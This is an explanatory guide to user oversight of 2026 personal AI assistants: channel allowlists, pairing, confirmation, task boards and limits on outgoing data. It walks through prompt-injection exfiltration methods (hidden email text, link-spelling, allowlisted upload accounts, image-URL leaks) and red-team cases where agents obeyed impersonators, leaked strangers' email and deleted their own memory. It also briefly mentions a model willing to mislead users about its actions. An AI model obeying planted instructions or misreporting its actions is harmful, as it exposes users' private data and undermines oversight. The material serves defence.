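# Human oversight of personal AI assistants: confirmation steps, shared task boards and restricted channels

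## Personal AI assistants and the three ways of keeping control over them

A personal AI assistant is an AI agent that acts for one person, its user, and should follow that person's instructions. It works through the user's accounts, devices and services to read mail, keep a calendar, buy things and write to other people, often while the user is away. Human oversight here means whatever the user does to decide in advance what the assistant may do, to learn what it is doing, and to stop it.

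Users mostly keep control of a personal AI assistant in three ways. They can restrict its channels, which are the routes by which messages reach or leave it, such as a chat account, a mailbox or a phone number. They can require confirmation, which means the assistant needs a yes to one specific action before carrying it out. They can also share a task board with the assistant, which is a lasting list of tasks, usually in columns by status, that both can read and edit. All three take up some of the time the assistant was supposed to save, so users have to decide how much of each is worth having.

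Designers have faced a version of that question for thirty years. AI Engineer's *Personal agents*, an online guide, goes back to Calendar Apprentice, a 1994 program that learned a person's scheduling habits and suggested how to fill in new appointments, and to Eric Horvitz's LookOut, a 1999 program that turned emails into calendar proposals. Horvitz weighed the benefit of stepping in against the disruption of interrupting, and he treated doing nothing as one of the program's options. Neither program could do much damage because the user could see and change its suggestions. The assistants that reached the public in 2026 can do more, since they can spend money and write to strangers.

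### How an assistant works

An assistant has two working parts: a model, and the software around it, which engineers call a harness. Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026), in *The Agent Board*, describe how the two take turns. (All three work for Corvic, a company that builds a harness with a task board inside it. That is a reason for caution about their claims for boards, though hardly about this description.)

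Suppose the user writes, "Move my dentist appointment to next week, and tell my sister I can make lunch on Thursday." The software sends the model this message, the conversation history and a list of available tools, such as tools for reading the calendar, editing it, searching mail and sending a message. The model replies with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names one tool and fills in the details. Here, the first call might read next week's calendar. The software, not the model, runs the call, adds the result to the history and sends the longer history back so that the model can choose its next call. The loop ends when the model replies with an ordinary message instead of a tool call. Each operation that the assistant carries out through a tool is an action.

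The cycle can run without a person. The software can continue it for as long as the model proposes calls, and restart it when a timer fires or an email arrives. Muse, the assistant that Meta launched in September 2026, continues longer tasks while its app is closed and contacts the user if there is news or a decision to approve, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). Hunt and colleagues give examples of work that outlasts a single session: a crawl of a documentation site that takes an hour, a nightly process that finishes at 3 a.m., and a review by someone who is asleep.

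The three controls act at different points of this loop. The model learns about its task only through the history, so anyone who can add text to the history can influence the next call. Restricting channels limits who can add text and where the resulting messages can go. After the model proposes an action and before the software executes it, a gate can ask the user to confirm it. A gate is software outside the model that holds an action until its conditions are met. The task board is kept outside the history, so the user can check it without reading through a transcript.

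An instruction such as "always ask before you send" is weaker than a gate, because it is just another piece of text in the assistant's history and the model may misjudge it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) sorts protective measures by layer: the model, the guardrails and architecture, the harness, and the tools. An ordinary user can do little about the model, and most of the settings they can change belong to the other layers.

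### What arrived in 2026

At the start of the year, running an assistant took some technical skill. In a Wall Street Journal column, republished by Hindustan Times as *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?*, Nicole Nguyen recalls enthusiasts buying Mac Minis in bulk to run agents at home. She found installing OpenClaw, a popular program of this kind, exasperating. The later products run the assistant in the maker's cloud and let people use it through a chat window.

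SpaceXAI launched Grok Bot on August 11. Its announcement, *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), describes a team of agents, called Bots, that share a cloud computer, sign into the user's apps and inboxes, message one another and return to the user only when something needs approval. The announcement does not list which actions require approval, but it quotes a salesperson who feels two to three times more efficient because the Bot works without review.

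Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that Meta announced Muse on September 8. Muse needs access to accounts that include email, calendar, financial, health and fitness, and smart-home apps, according to SiliconANGLE. Users choose which apps Muse can access and whether it can only read email or also send it. Muse asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and it can use stored passwords and payment details without seeing them. A second agent, Sentinel, runs separately from Muse on the same virtual machine and must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet.

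OpenAI followed with dots, its personal agents, on September 29. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can use more than 4,000 apps through plugins, according to the announcement quoted in Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. When a dot does research unasked, its tools can read but cannot send messages or change anything. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) explains that users can write rules that let a dot act alone, make it wait for approval or block an action. Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* adds that password changes and permanent deletions require explicit consent.

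OpenAI's help pages show that apps connected to ChatGPT follow the general scheme. *Connected apps on ChatGPT* lists settings that run from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". The approval card in *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* is a confirmation request, a message that shows the user a proposed action and asks for approval. The user can refuse the action, allow it once or, in some cases, choose "Always allow", which is a standing permission that approves a whole class of actions in advance.

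Instinct comes from a small startup, and the information about it here comes from press reports. Users message it from the iPhone's Messages app to have it shop, book flights and order cars, according to another Journal article, which Mint carried. Nguyen found that, unlike the other agents she tried, Instinct didn't let her watch its browser live or take over the browser to type in a password herself.

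All of these products get more useful with more access, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* notes of dots and their competitors. Users who want the benefit are therefore under steady pressure to connect more accounts. Jesse Levey, a startup founder, tried to have Muse manage his three children's activities, but found the schedules scattered across texts, WhatsApp, email, calendars and, by his estimate, perhaps 65 different apps, and gave up. The safeguards described above are also only what the makers say about their own products, and early users have had more trouble than those descriptions suggest.

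### Four sources of harm

An unwanted message or purchase can come about in quite different ways, and the remedy depends on which one it was.

An assistant may misunderstand a request. Annica Benning, a communications professional in San Francisco, had returned a swimsuit and asked Instinct to show her some alternatives. It sent her a link to approve its selection. She says she never approved it, but an email then arrived confirming the purchase. By her account, Instinct treated a request for options as an order, and the approval step failed to stop the purchase. She says the approval step failed because Instinct sends approval links for credit-card payments and this purchase used store credit. If she is right, the makers made approval depend on the payment method when they should have required it for every purchase.

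An assistant may also identify the right task but carry it out badly. Benning had also left her New York dinner reservations to Instinct, which booked a table at a restaurant with a no-show fee of $50 a head for an evening when she had other plans, even though it had information about those plans. Shalini Dinesh of Austin had Muse organize her son's birthday party. Muse did the hard parts well, but treated two invited children with the same first name as one child. James Frakes, who sells vacant land in Los Angeles, let Muse follow up with silent buyers without his approval but told it to flag any offers. One night it sent a dozen buyers the message "$1" for parcels that typically cost $20,000 to $100,000. A Meta spokeswoman attributed a similar case to a display error that put incorrect characters into outgoing messages, and said the company had resolved it. That makes it more a software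 fault than a choice by the assistant, but from the user's side, the task was still right and the execution wrong.

In a prompt injection, an outsider plants text in something the assistant reads, such as an email or a web page, and the assistant wrongly treats it as an instruction. This works because the user's words and the outsider's reach the model in the same history, and the model cannot reliably tell which ones to obey. For example, a message that looks like a delivery notice might contain a line telling the assistant to forward recent invoices to an unfamiliar address. Meta's *Practical AI agent security* lists leaked private data and forced actions on the user's behalf among the possible results. None of the users in the two Journal articles reports such an attack, but this is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because a victim may never notice one forwarded email.

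Finally, a message that is harmless in itself may go to the wrong audience. Shane Mac, a chief executive in Nashville, kept two Grok Bots: "Personal CFO", with read-only access to his bank accounts, and "Chief of Staff", linked to his company's Slack. An employee alerted him that his checking and savings balances, the costs of a house project and his recurring bills had appeared in a team channel. The agent had confused chat groups with similar names. Mac said it "handled an ambiguous instruction badly" and that the Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem. He had believed that his personal and work arrangements were separate, but SpaceXAI's announcement describes Bots that share a computer and pass context to one another, so giving them different names did little to keep their information apart.

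### What each control can reach

| Source of harm | Restricted channels | Confirmation | Task board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood request | Little effect | Stops it, if the user sees what is about to happen | Can expose the misreading before work starts |
| Bad choice of means | Little effect | Stops it only where the flaw is visible in the request | Helps the user find and repair it |
| Planted instruction | Keeps strangers from giving orders directly and limits where data can go | Stops a visible payment or message, but not the reading that led to it | May reveal a task the user never set |
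| Wrong audience | Rules out destinations the assistant never needs | Stops it, if the recipient is plain to see | Usually too late |

The main tool for restricting channels is an allowlist, which blocks all senders or destinations except those listed. Some assistants also use pairing, where the owner admits a new sender by approving a one-time code. Mac's case illustrates why destinations matter as much as sources. His bank connection stayed read-only, but the leak went out through Slack. A finance agent that could send messages only to Mac's own chat could not have posted there. But an allowlist doesn't stop an assistant from posting to the wrong group if both groups are permitted. It also gives limited protection against prompt injection, because the planted text is usually in mail or web pages that the user wants the assistant to read.

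Confirmation has the widest reach because it can stop harm from any of the four sources, provided that the action requires confirmation and the request shows the detail that matters. If the assistant had asked Benning to confirm a table on a particular evening, she would have known at once that she was busy. *Personal agents* separates confirmation from clarification, where the assistant asks what the user means. A clarifying question ("do you want me to buy one, or only to show you some?") would have resolved the swimsuit case earlier and with less effort.

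Confirmation steps depend on users' attention, which declines when they have to answer many requests. This decline is called approval fatigue, and it leads users to keep approving actions without judging them. *Personal agents* warns against asking constantly because repeated prompts can encourage reflexive approval. Some products use an automated reviewer, a second model or classifier that allows or blocks some proposed actions in the user's place.

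A task board can't stop an agent by itself, but it gives users a chance to notice problems. Dinesh caught the missing guest because she checked the list, and a user who sees "buy replacement swimsuit" among the planned tasks can object before any money is spent. OpenAI already shows a dot's activity as in progress, scheduled or completed, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching*. Hunt and colleagues argue that the 2026 products control what an agent may do but keep no lasting record of who asked for what and who took it on. That looks overstated for Muse, at least, because Meta promises a complete audit trail of what the agent has done and plans to do.

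The harder problem is that a board entry written by the assistant is only its own account of what it did. Business Standard reports that, the day before dots appeared, OpenAI shelved a more powerful model that had shown a high willingness to mislead users about its actions. It is safer to rely on a record that the surrounding software writes as each action runs.

### A day of 60 actions

The running example is a user whose assistant carries out 60 actions a day: 40 reads (opening an email, checking a calendar, loading a web page), 12 drafts or calendar edits, 6 messages to other people, and 2 purchases or deletions. The numbers are invented, only so that the burdens of oversight can be counted.

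The boundaries between the groups need care because some actions could fit more than one. *Personal agents* points out that a draft saved in Gmail is already a stored object in the mailbox, although nobody else receives it. It also notes that in Google's calendar, notifying the attendees is a separate choice from creating the event. In the example, a calendar edit that sends an invitation counts as a message.

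If the assistant asks about every action, the user answers 60 requests a day, or one every 16 minutes over 16 waking hours. Exempting reads reduces this to 20. Asking only about messages, purchases and deletions leaves 8, and asking only about purchases and deletions leaves 2. At half a minute per answer (also an invented figure), the user spends 30, 10, 4 or 1 minutes a day answering, depending on the policy.

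Skipping confirmation for the 40 reads is less risky than it may look. Planted instructions get in through these reads, but a request to open an email does not show the user what the email contains, so the user would have almost no basis for approving or refusing it. Restricted channels have to provide most of the protection at this stage. Confirmation makes the most sense for the 8 outgoing or hard-to-reverse actions, which would have included Mac's leak. Most of the 12 drafts and edits are easy to undo, as long as the board shows them to the user.

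## Limiting who can give the assistant instructions

An assistant that takes instructions by chat has to distinguish its user's messages from other people's. The model cannot do this reliably because it receives text, perhaps with a sender's name attached, and anyone can type a name. The software that passes messages to the model can do this better because it can check which account sent a message and block it before it reaches the model.

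OpenClaw is a useful example because its access rules and security failures are both public. Its *Security trust model* says that most failures involve no clever attack and happen because someone messages the bot and it obeys. The document advises owners to decide first who can talk to the assistant, then where it can act, and to rely on the model last, assuming that someone will manage to manipulate it.

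They also point out that everyone who can message an assistant shares its authority to use tools. If the assistant has access to the user's mail and bank card, every sender the software lets through in effect has access too. In practice, "one trusted user" means that only one person's accounts can start a task, even if someone else's message sounds plausible.

### What models do when anyone can ask

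In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people other than the owner can write to an assistant. They set up six OpenClaw agents, four running on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, and let twenty AI researchers try to break them for two weeks. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to Discord, a group chat service. Each had an owner who administered it, but other people could reach it through the same channels. The agents could run any command on their machines and edit their own instruction files.

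Two of the agents, Mira and Doug, did most of what a non-owner asked, such as listing, creating and transferring files, even when it didn't benefit their owner. Another researcher complained to an agent named Ash about lost emails and accused it of a privacy breach. He said time was short and asked for a list of all emails since the day before. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subjects. When he asked for the contents, it gave him the full text of nine emails that had nothing to do with him.

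Another agent, Jarvis, refused when a non-owner asked for the social security number in an email. When asked for the whole email instead, it sent everything, including the number, a bank account and medical details. Jarvis responded to how the request sounded when it should have considered who made it.

The impersonation case is the most useful one for anyone setting up an assistant. A researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. Ash had already turned that researcher down in one channel, and there it noticed that the account's permanent user ID had not changed and refused again. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange. This time Ash accepted the name, deleted the files that held its memory and configuration, and handed over administrative access. After the two weeks ended, one of the team used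 the same trick to have Ash email a false accusation against a named person to its whole contact list.

Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions. That would help, but like any instruction it relies on the model's judgment, whereas software can check each sender's ID against a list.

The study shows that these failures can happen but not how often, because the researchers were looking for single counterexamples and did not record every failed attempt. Several of them had tried to pose as an owner before one succeeded. The agents also resisted many attempts, and one rejected more than 14 variations on fake system commands and invented administrator tags. The agents' unusually broad permissions made the damage worse than it would be in a cautious setup, and newer models may judge strangers better. Most importantly, the researchers gave non-owners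 access on purpose, so the experiment tested the models' judgment and provides little evidence about how well an access list would have worked.

### Direct messages and pairing

OpenClaw applies its policy for direct messages before it processes them. For each channel, the owner picks one of the four policies that OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* describes.

| Policy | A direct message from an unknown sender | Where it fits |
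|---|---|---|
| Pairing (the usual default) | The sender gets a code, and the message goes no further | The user expects to admit someone now and then |
| Allowlist | OpenClaw blocks it and sends no code | The set of senders is fixed |
| Open | The model receives it | A public bot with nothing private behind it |
| Disabled | OpenClaw ignores it, as it does every direct message | A channel that the assistant uses only in groups |

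An owner can't choose the open policy by accident very easily, because it also requires a wildcard entry in the allowlist.

Suppose the user's sister writes to the assistant for the first time under the pairing policy. OpenClaw replies with an eight-character code that omits easily confused characters, such as O and 0. Her message doesn't reach the model. The user then opens the list of access requests in OpenClaw's control panel, checks the sender's ID and approves or dismisses the request. The user can also approve it by typing the code on the command line. If the user doesn't respond within an hour, the code expires and she has to start again.

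According to OpenClaw's *Pairing*, each channel account holds at most three pending requests and ignores new ones until a place frees up. This keeps strangers from flooding the user with requests, but three strangers who write at the same time can also keep out someone the user knows, such as a sister, for an hour. Dismissing a request does not block the sender, who can ask again later.

The code ties a request to a chat account but does not establish who is using it, so a user who gets a request from "Anna" should call Anna and have her read the code out before approving it. The check takes a minute and happens once per person, so pairing takes far less time than any control that requires approval for individual actions.

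OpenClaw gives one or more accounts the role of command owner, which allows them to change the configuration, restart the program and approve commands. If no command owner exists yet, approving a sender from the command line automatically makes that sender the owner. In the control panel, this promotion is a separate choice. Someone who installs OpenClaw from the command line and approves a relative's account before their own would therefore make the relative the command owner. The setup wizard avoids this by letting users register their own account first.

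OpenClaw's *Security and access control* warns that a few workplace channels, including ClickClack, admit all workspace members by default instead of using pairing.

### Group chats

A group chat includes people the user did not choose, so OpenClaw has separate rules for groups. OpenClaw's *Groups* describes three checks that each message goes through in a fixed order.

1. The group policy decides whether the assistant takes part at all. It can be open, disabled or, by default, restricted to an allowlist.
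2. The allowlists decide which groups count and which people in them can start a task. If the list of groups is empty, OpenClaw blocks all group messages.
3. The message has to mention the assistant, unless the owner has turned that requirement off for the group.

On most channels, replying to one of the assistant's messages counts as mentioning it, but an unlisted sender who replies still fails the second check.

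The mention requirement is meant to keep the assistant quiet while people talk to each other. It does not verify who is writing, since anyone in an open group can type the assistant's name. A message that does not mention the assistant may also reach the model later, because OpenClaw keeps it as background for the next message that mentions the assistant.

The allowlists control who can start a task, while a separate setting controls whose messages the model can read. By default, OpenClaw gives the model quoted messages and thread history from everyone, whether or not they are on the list. An owner can restrict this background to listed senders, but the assistant then misses what others said in the conversation. Even a perfect sender list does not stop instructions planted in mail.

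WhatsApp has no separate account type for bots. If OpenClaw runs on the user's own account, it can see and answer in every group the user belongs to. Partly for this reason, the developers recommend giving the assistant its own phone number and email account in most setups. If something goes wrong, the user can then cut off the assistant's accounts without affecting their own.

### Shared and separate sessions

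OpenClaw calls a stored conversation history a session. By default it puts direct messages from all channels into a single session, so that a user can begin a task on one device and continue it on another. This suits a single user, but once a second person can write to the assistant, it leaks private information, because the history the model uses to answer Bob includes what Alice told the assistant in private. OpenClaw recommends a setting that gives each sender on each channel a separate session. Another setting joins the accounts of one person who writes from several channels.

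Separate sessions keep conversations apart, but they don't limit which accounts the assistant can access. If Bob asks it to search Alice's mailbox, it can still do so from his session. The developers state that a session's identifier only routes messages and does not authorize anything.

Another default setting weakens the separation between conversations. OpenClaw gives its agents tools for looking up past sessions, and an agent that does not run in a sandbox (a restricted environment) can use them to read and search every session in the installation, including other people's transcripts. The owner can restrict this access and should do so as well as separating the sessions, because either change alone would still let Bob find out what Alice said by asking the agent.

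The developers do not regard this as a flaw, because they support only one trust boundary per installation. According to OpenClaw, the boundary can contain a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. People who do not trust each other need separate installations with separate credentials, preferably on separate machines.

### Sharing an assistant with a household or a team

A shared assistant has advantages. Two parents can ask it who is collecting the children without having to update each other on what they've arranged. In a small team, a colleague can have it move a meeting while its main user is on a plane. With a single-user channel, all of these requests go through one person, which creates the kind of bottleneck the assistant was supposed to remove.

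A user who lets someone else instruct the assistant gives up the assurance that a message in their name came from them. Suppose the user lets a partner give the assistant instructions, but only the user's accounts are connected. The partner writes, "Tell the school we can't make Tuesday." The assistant sends the email from the user's mailbox, and the school can't tell that someone else asked for it. The partner could also accept an invitation, cancel a dentist appointment or order something with the saved card. Most of this will be harmless between people who run a household together. Some of it will be confusing, since "cancel my appointment" could now refer to either person's appointment and the assistant may pick the wrong calendar entry.

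When someone other than the user gives the assistant instructions, confirmation helps only if the request reaches the user whose money or name is at stake. A partner who has just asked for a purchase will naturally approve it, so a confirmation request shown in the same chat adds nothing.

Some OpenClaw channels let the owner give different senders in a group chat different tools. A partner could, for example, use the calendar and a shopping list but not send mail. These rules can identify people by display name, username or permanent ID, and Ash's experience is a good reason to use only the ID. Two people could also run separate assistants, each with only one person's accounts, and share a calendar between them. This prevents either person from writing in the other's name, but it means setting up and paying for a second assistant, and neither assistant has access to the other's conversations.

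A sensible test for letting someone else instruct the assistant is whether the user would leave that person alone with their unlocked phone. Many people would do this with a spouse, but few would with a whole team at work, where separate assistants are the better choice. A family group that includes teenagers and their friends' parents also fails the test, even if everyone in it is nice.

### How the lists have failed

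These rules protect the user only if the software applies them everywhere, and in 2026 OpenClaw's developers fixed several places where it did not. They publish these faults as advisories, which public databases such as OSV and the GitLab Advisory Database collect.

Approving someone for direct messages is supposed to give them no rights in groups. This rule first failed on iMessage, where people the owner had approved only for direct messages could pass the check for a group, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-26328* (2026). The developers fixed that in February, in version 2026.2.14. The same rule then turned out to fail in version 2026.2.25 on Signal, according to OSV's *GHSA-wm8r-w8pf-2v6w* (2026), and on BlueBubbles, an optional add-on for iMessage. Version 2026.2.26 moved the rule into code that the channels share. This was the better repair, because each separate implementation of the rule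 can have its own bug.

The severity scores for these faults range from low to medium. In GitLab's *GHSA-25pw-4h6w-qwvm* (2026), the developers describe the BlueBubbles case as a "constrained authorization-consistency issue". That seems fair, since the fault did not let in strangers and only allowed someone the owner had already approved to give orders in the wrong place. It could still have worried a user who had approved a plumber only to text about one appointment.

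Only the owner or an administrator is supposed to be able to change the lists of permitted senders, but this restriction has also failed. GitLab's *GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9* (2026), published in March, concerns connected programs that could use their permission to write messages to alter the lists. The following month, GitLab's *GHSA-vc32-h5mq-453v* (2026) reported that an approved sender who was not the owner could attempt to change the list for a different channel. The developers rated that fault low in severity, but faults of this kind deserve more attention than their scores suggest. Changes to a list persist, so someone with a narrow permission could use it to give themselves or a friend a lasting one.

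A sender list also has to identify people by something they cannot change. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28480* (2026) explains that OpenClaw could match Telegram senders by username. Telegram usernames can pass from one person to another, so a new holder might have inherited the previous holder's access. OpenClaw now accepts only Telegram's permanent numeric IDs in its sender lists. Ash failed because of the same weakness, though in that case the model, not the software, relied on a name.

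Finally, an empty allowlist should admit nobody. GitLab describes a BlueBubbles fault in which an empty or missing list authorized direct-message senders. The Twitch add-on let any user who could mention the bot reach the agent if the owner had not specified which roles to admit, and the voice-call add-on let in anonymous callers despite an allowlist, according to GitLab. These faults were worse than the ones about groups because they let strangers in, though they affected only owners who had installed the add-ons. Even now, an empty list on a channel leaves OpenClaw's typed commands effectively open there, so users should enter at least their own account.

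Another flaw was reported after these repairs. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-w5ww-7chg-mxcq* (2026) described buttons in Telegram messages that could bypass the list of people allowed to give commands. Outsiders can read OpenClaw's code and report what they find, so its faults are easier to count than those of the assistants that Meta, OpenAI or SpaceXAI run in their own clouds. These reports therefore don't show that OpenClaw is worse than those assistants.

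The pattern supports keeping the list very short. Rights that carry over into groups, and approved senders who can edit the list, matter only when the user has approved someone else. A user who had approved only their own account and installed updates promptly was hardly exposed to either problem.

### A setup and a test for the example user

The user with 60 actions a day gives all the orders alone, so the list can have one person on it. On OpenClaw, the setup takes six steps:

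1. Give the assistant its own phone number or chat account.
2. Set the direct-message policy to allowlist and enter the permanent ID of the user's own account as the only sender.
3. Register that same account as the command owner.
4. Disable group messages.
5. Leave direct messages in one shared session, since nobody else can write.
6. Run the program's built-in security audit, which reports settings that have drifted from the safe defaults.

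This limit adds no confirmation requests to the user's day, but it can block replies to the 6 messages a day that go to other people. If the assistant texts the user's sister from its own number, OpenClaw drops her reply because her account is not on the list. Approving her would let her replies through but would also let her give the assistant orders. The user can avoid this by having the assistant ask people to reply to the user directly, or by having it write from the user's mailbox, where replies arrive as mail to read and add little to the 40 daily reads.

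To test the arrangement, the user sends the assistant a harmless question with a recognizable answer, such as "What's on my calendar tomorrow?", from an account that is not on the list, such as a friend's. The assistant should not reply under the allowlist policy, and should reply only with a code under pairing. The user should also check the assistant's log, because it may have opened the calendar without replying. Then the user changes the friend's display name to their own and asks again, which repeats the trick that worked on Ash.

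A user who wants to admit other people can run further tests. They can approve the friend's account for direct messages only, then message the assistant from it in a group where it is not on the list. If the assistant answers, the approval has carried over to the group. From the same account, they can also ask the assistant to add a third person to the list, which the account should not be able to do, and ask what the user discussed with the assistant that morning. Afterwards, the user can remove the friend's approval and send the calendar question again to check that the removal worked. These messages are worth sending again after an update, since updates can change how the software applies these rules.

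## Limiting what the assistant reads and where it can send

An assistant that takes orders only from its user still reads a lot of text by other people. Shops, clients and strangers email the user, anyone with the address can send a calendar invitation, and web pages can contain anything. The sender list does not check this material, which reaches the model as the result of tool calls the user wanted it to make.

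In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) traces prompt injection to the trait that makes language models useful, their ability to follow instructions in ordinary language. He named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs data as commands. A model doesn't always follow planted instructions. Its output varies from run to run, so the same email can fail once and work later. Telling the model to ignore instructions in emails makes an attack less likely to succeed, but an attacker can keep rewording the text.

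### From an email to an outgoing message

Suppose the user has the assistant summarize new mail every morning, and a stranger sends what looks like an invoice reminder. Below the visible text, the stranger has added a request, in white letters on a white background, to collect recent bank statements and send them to an outside address.

1. The user asks for the summary. The request comes from the right account, so the sender list lets it through.
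2. The model proposes reading the new mail. The software does so and adds the text to the history, including the white letters, which the model receives like any other words.
3. The model takes the hidden lines as part of its task and proposes searching the mailbox for statements. This is another read, so it probably needs no confirmation.
4. The software adds the statements to the history. Nothing has left the user's accounts yet.
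5. The model proposes an email to the outside address with the statements in it. If no gate holds the email, the software sends it.
6. The model writes the summary, which may not mention any of this.

*Introducing GREMLIN, My AI-Powered Assistant*, a blog post by an OpenClaw user named John, describes early installations that answered hidden requests for passwords and financial statements, though it gives no details of any one case. The users had good reasons to grant every permission these attacks used.

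The fifth step doesn't require an email tool. Willison points out that any web request can carry data out, even one that only loads an image. The assistant can add the stolen text to the end of a web address, and whoever runs the site can read it in the site's log. Some of the example user's 40 daily reads are web pages, so those reads could also carry data out.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

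Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so removing any one of them prevents the theft, even if the attacker fools the model.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a rule for developers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within one session:

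- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should not work autonomously, and a person or another reliable check must approve its actions. Meta applies the rule to an imaginary Email-Bot. Developers can let the bot read mail only from trusted senders, remove its access to private data, or let it send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. If the bot read only trusted senders, it would miss most delivery notices, and an attacker who took over a friend's account could still reach it. Without private data, it couldn't do much with a mailbox. Limiting where it can send is therefore the most practical choice for a personal assistant.

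The example user's assistant has all three properties as soon as it opens the morning's mail. The two versions of the rule require approval for different actions. Meta's third property covers any change of state, so under a strict reading the user must answer requests for all 20 actions that are not reads, which takes about 10 minutes a day. Willison is concerned with theft, so his version covers only actions that could carry data out: the 6 messages, any purchases, and web requests that could contain private text. His narrower version works well for drafts and private calendar edits, which can go ahead without approval because nobody else sees them and the user can undo them. But deletions should still need approval, as in Meta's version, because a planted instruction to empty a folder does harm without sending anything.

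The rule applies to a session, so Meta also allows an agent to change configuration partway through it. An assistant could look up hotels on the web without access to private data, then lose its web connection before it opens the user's calendar to compare dates. The user would have to make or approve the booking. Starting a new session helps only if it carries over no untrusted text. If the assistant saves a web page's text to its memory and loads it the next day, any instruction planted in the page comes back with it.

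The argument for both versions is that an assistant can't use a tool it doesn't have, however the attacker words the email. This argument isn't based on a measured reduction in attacks. A filter can miss an attack, and Willison considers products that claim to catch 95% of attacks inadequate because attackers can look for the other 5%. Models and filters have improved since he wrote that. In August 2026 Anthropic made strong claims for the defenses of its coding assistant, but Willison wrote in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that he wanted more independent confirmation before relying on them.

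### Read-only connections and filtered mail

The simplest limit is a connection that can read an account but not write to it. Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector for its assistant Claude can read and search with its write tools off, and organizations that connected before those tools existed need an administrator to approve the wider permissions. OpenAI offers ChatGPT users permission levels labeled "Allow read", "Allow low-risk" and "Allow all" in some menus. The standard account-wide selector omits "Allow all", though that level may be available for a single app.

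An assistant with read-only access to a mailbox can't email the stolen statements, but it can still read the hidden text and may be able to send the statements through its browser. It can also find the email about Thursday's lunch and draft an answer, but the user has to send it.

Some mail is too risky for the assistant to read. A password-reset link can give an attacker control of another account, and in Willison's sample attack, the attacker asks an assistant to forward such emails and then delete them. The email connection in Meta's Muse filters out reset links, login links and one-time codes, according to *Meta just launched its most important product since WhatsApp and Instagram* (UncoverAlpha, 2026), an investor newsletter's summary of Meta's technical description. The user then has to enter login codes themselves, which takes a few seconds and seems well worth it.

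### Messages that go only to the user

John's assistant, GREMLIN, can read his work and personal email and edit his calendar, but it can send messages only to him. Even with this limit, it sends him a morning briefing, warns him about calendar conflicts, searches his mail and compares flights.

But it could not arrange meetings, the chore John most wanted to hand over. It drafted replies, and he pasted them into emails himself, which he says "kind of defeats the purpose." An assistant that can write only to its user also can't book a table by email.

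John's solution was a small program that sends emails from fixed templates. GREMLIN can fill in only a limited set of details, such as dates and times, and John approves or denies each email in Slack. A planted instruction might still make GREMLIN offer a bad time, but GREMLIN would have trouble fitting a bank statement into the template. This is a good compromise for repetitive messages, although most users couldn't build it themselves.

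GREMLIN also has a web browser, which it has used to book flights and restaurant tables. John acknowledges that an email could in theory trick it into doing things on the web, so by the strict rule his assistant can still communicate externally. To limit the possible damage, he withholds passwords for services where he couldn't reverse a mistake.

Even a message to the user can leak data. In May 2026 Willison reported that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. An attacker could make it include an external image whose address contained private information. When the user opened the email, the mail program requested the image and sent that information to the attacker's site. Messages from an assistant should therefore be plain text, or the program that displays them should block external images.

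### Lists of permitted websites

An allowlist can also cover the websites an assistant contacts. Willison considers outgoing connections the easiest of the three properties to restrict without making an assistant much less useful, but he has also collected several cases where data leaked despite an allowlist.

By default, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, could contact only sites on an approved list, which included Anthropic's own file storage service. In January 2026, researchers at PromptArmor showed that an attacker could plant text that made the assistant upload the user's files to the attacker's account on that service. The list did not restrict which accounts could receive files.

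In July, Ayush Paul found a subtler gap in Claude's tool for opening web pages. The tool refused addresses that the model had composed, but it accepted links on a page it had already opened. Paul built a site with one link per letter and a false notice saying that assistants had to spell out their user's name. Claude followed the links one at a time, revealing the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed the gap by stopping the tool from following links on pages it opens, so Claude can no longer use it to click from page to page.

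OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began reaching personal ChatGPT accounts in June, limits outgoing web requests more broadly. It does not stop planted text from reaching the model or corrupting an answer. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, said the mode makes ChatGPT less useful and is meant for people at elevated risk. Willison likes the design because fixed rules enforce it, but he infers from its existence that ChatGPT's normal settings don't offer robust protection against a determined attacker.

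### Sentinel's checkpoint on outgoing traffic

Meta says that Sentinel, the second agent that has to approve whatever Muse sends to the internet, asks the user for permission when needed. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) adds that Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorizes the traffic and notifies the user if it finds none. Tarek Sheasha, a vice president at Meta, says Muse can't override Sentinel.

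According to UncoverAlpha, which draws on Sheasha's technical post, Sentinel can allow a request, deny it or ask the user. It considers the request's destination and content, and what the program making the request has read. Each program that Muse runs as a tool starts "clean" and becomes "tainted" once it reads personal data. Sentinel can automatically allow low-risk requests from clean programs, while requests from tainted programs go to the approval process.

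This comes close to enforcing the trifecta in software, because the check becomes stricter once the assistant has both private data and a way to send it out. The assistant can look up a restaurant's opening hours without interrupting anyone. But most of the example user's 6 daily messages draw on mail or the calendar, so the distinction probably prevents few questions about them.

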